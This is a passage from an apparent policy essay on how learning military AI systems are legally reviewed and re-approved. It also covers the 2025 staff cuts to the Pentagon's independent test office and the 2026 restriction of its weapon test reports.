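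A jammer that learns during a sortie is even harder to review. Article 36 is meant to stop unlawful weapons before anyone uses them, so a review after the jammer has learned something comes too late. Lawyers would have to assess in advance everything it could learn before its next review, so they too depend on the limits its makers build in. Two jammers from different squadrons might need separate reviews if they had learned different things.

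A fresh review might also have missed the problem with the lorry. American reviewers ask whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, is inherently indiscriminate or belongs to a prohibited category. A drone that mislabels one civilian vehicle in 6,000 would very likely pass. Reviewers can attach conditions, though. Buchan gives the example of an armed autonomous vehicle that tells soldiers from civilians well at low speed in good weather but badly at high speed in bad weather. A reviewer could turn that into guidance for commanders, but only if testing had revealed the weakness. Buchan adds that if nobody can explain why a system has a good record, its compliance with the law "may be more luck than judgement".

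Some targeting software may not get a legal review in the United States. Buchan argues that Article 36 covers systems that help people choose targets, even if a person makes the final decision, because such systems are a means of warfare. But he notes that the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A tool such as Maven, which finds and ranks targets but doesn't fire at them, could fall outside that category.

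More than 170 states have joined the treaty, but Buchan cites an estimate that fewer than 20 are known to review new weapons. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews*, described the procedures of nine states, including Britain and the United States, from officials' answers to a questionnaire. The reviews are usually secret, so outsiders cannot check how any state has treated a retrained model. Under the Red Cross guidance, a state that buys a weapon must also do its own review and cannot rely on the manufacturer's or another state's opinion that the weapon is lawful.

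The Army lawyers are mainly concerned with speed. They call the Army's central review office a "single point of failure" that cannot keep pace with innovation at the front. They suggest that legal advisers in combat units draft preliminary reviews, or that headquarters approve a base system and let lawyers in the theatre of war approve modifications to it. Delegation would at least put a lawyer's name on each version. It would also move the decision closer to the commander who wants the weapon, and Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field have the technical knowledge to review complex AI. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) turns for guidance to cyber weapons, whose reviewers have already had to decide when an evolving tool needs another review.

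### How renewal can be stronger than one signature

Now suppose the drone's approval ends after six months or when the maker retrains the recogniser, whichever comes first, and a named colonel is responsible for renewing it. In August the colonel receives a short file on version 2 with the test results, the list of untested cases, the developer's note about sheet metal and the lawyer's opinion. The colonel can renew the approval for attacks, restrict the drone to reporting, or let the approval lapse. If the colonel renews it for attacks and the drone then hits the lorry, investigators can see who approved it, when, and what warning that person had received. The April signature is much less useful to them, because it covers a version that the drone no longer carries.

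Richard and colleagues propose named owners and expiry conditions for language-model agents, and the same idea works for a recogniser. *Law at the Speed of AI* also proposes a registry recording whether each system's model is fixed, comes in numbered versions or has some other attested state. An identifiable officer would answer for each AI-enabled function, and an unauthorised learning update would be grounds for revoking approval. With such a registry, the commander could have looked up which version the drones carried. The registry is still only a proposal, and its entries would be only as reliable as the checks behind them.

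Renewing an approval improves accountability only if its owner can realistically refuse. A colonel will rarely refuse if that would ground the unit's only drones, so the unit needs a usable alternative, such as keeping version 1 for attacks. Anyone who overrules the colonel should also have to sign. Because owners change posts, each successor should have to accept the approval in writing within a few weeks or let it lapse, so that the file doesn't keep listing someone who has left.

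Owners also need time to read what they sign. An owner responsible for 40 systems with four releases each has 160 renewals a year. With 12 releases each, the total is 480, or about two every working day, and the owner will start to approve them by habit. The record of refusals is a useful check on this. If one release in 20 gives good grounds for refusal, and the owner notices only half of those cases, the chance of 160 renewals without a refusal is about 2%, so an owner who has never refused one is probably not reading the files.

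Making named people responsible also has drawbacks. Engineers who write down a weakness create evidence against themselves, and a colonel who expects blame for every error may refuse sound updates. American aviation regulators deal with a similar problem by waiving some penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An army could similarly protect people who give written warnings.

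This depends on programmes keeping such files, but in the October 2026 survey of ten Pentagon AI projects, officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment. Somebody outside the programme also has to read a sample of the files, because the owner and the developer may both want the update in service and could agree on a file with too little in it. The independent test office is the obvious candidate in the United States.

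### The independent test office since May 2025

The office is much smaller than it was. In a memo dated 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the fielding of weapons, and he projected savings of $300 million a year. The Pentagon said the order would return the office to the oversight role Congress had intended and place more trust in the services. The cut fitted Hegseth's later approach to AI, which put speed first.

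Figures for the cut differ because they measure different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reported that only 106 of the 126 posts were filled. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) reported a fall from about 94 staff to 46, including 15 people in uniform. The magazine estimated that the order also ended the work of 100 to 200 contract staff.

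The office has since recovered some posts. Military Times reports that it had 45 by September 2025, and GAO still counted 45 in January 2026, just over a third of the original number. By January, the team that assesses cyber security had nine of its ten posts back, but the land warfare team had only five of 19. The office also closed two directorates, including the one for emerging technologies, where one might expect to find work on testing AI.

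The list of programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after ranging from 237 to 266 in the four years before the drop. Some programmes had finished testing, the department had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that some no longer needed oversight. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2026), a watchdog group, gives a different count for 2025, a fall from 251 to 152. On GAO's figures, the office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the staff cut and nearly four after staffing partly recovered. Some of those posts are administrative.

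The office's coverage is thinnest in the middle tier, where it covered 15 of roughly 110 programmes in February 2026, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. The law does not explicitly place middle-tier programmes under the office.

GAO reported on 30 June 2026 that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The staff who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had more programmes to follow, some in fields they did not know, and GAO noted gaps in electronic warfare. The staff had also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. They believed weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

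GAO identified no such weapon, but this is weak reassurance because only a year had passed and an undocumented fault is hard to find. The warnings come largely from the office's own staff, who have an interest in its size. However, official figures for posts and programmes support their warnings.

The Pentagon's case has some outside support. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force Secretary, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office's scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back "might make some sense". He called the office burdensome but thought that it added value and that Congress saw it as an honest broker. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon acquisition under President Biden, called the office "the hammer" that makes the services test thoroughly.

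In a letter of 12 August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross wrote that the department had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation, and they asked who had calculated the $300 million savings figure (Senator Warren's office, 2026). Even if the figure is right, it is 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion defence budget the department has proposed for 2027. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the order "reckless and damaging" in 2025.

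Congress has also pushed back in law. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary to request enough money for the Director to carry out the office's duties. The statement accompanying that year's spending law gave the office 60 days to report on how the reorganisation had affected testing, but the office had not reported by May 2026. In June it was still analysing its workload.

The loss of senior rank may matter as much as the loss of posts. The office's deputy directors used to rank roughly level with two-star generals, and lower-ranking staff now fill those roles. GAO found that the old rank had helped get the services to take the office seriously. Someone who has to tell a general that an update is not ready needs that kind of standing.

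### Test reports behind an access card

Outsiders have also lost easy access to the office's findings. On 30 July 2026 its director, Amy Henninger, restricted 25 years of unclassified annual reports to people with a military access card, according to *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times. The change became public in August. The Pentagon said foreign adversaries could use AI to combine scattered unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses.

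This worry is reasonable for future reports, since a fact that is harmless alone can be revealing when combined with many others, but it is a poor reason to hide old reports that any foreign intelligence service could have copied years ago. The office did not remove the files at first. POGO found that they were still on the same website on 17 August, without links, and published its own copies.

The restriction may also be unlawful. The law on the office requires an unclassified version of the annual report that needs no distribution controls, and a separate statute requires the Pentagon to make its reports to Congress public. Greg Williams of POGO called the wording "extraordinarily plain". The Pentagon replied that defence partners could still read the reports. At her nomination hearing in 2025, Henninger had promised to keep the public informed about weapon problems "to the maximum extent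 possible".

Outsiders are losing other sources of information too. Earlier in 2026, defence officials blocked the public release of GAO's yearly report on the F-35 for the first time in more than 20 years. Annual reports were already too infrequent for software that changes every month, but outsiders could learn from them that testers had assessed one version while the services were flying another. A yearly list of the versions each service had fielded without an operational test would show this more clearly and reveal little about how to defeat them.

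Congress may soon return to the subject. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and Reed is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. GAO has given lawmakers questions to consider, including whether to add middle-tier programmes to the office's mandate, whether its deputies should regain their senior rank, and whether it needs its own store of test data. None of them deals with systems that change after fielding.
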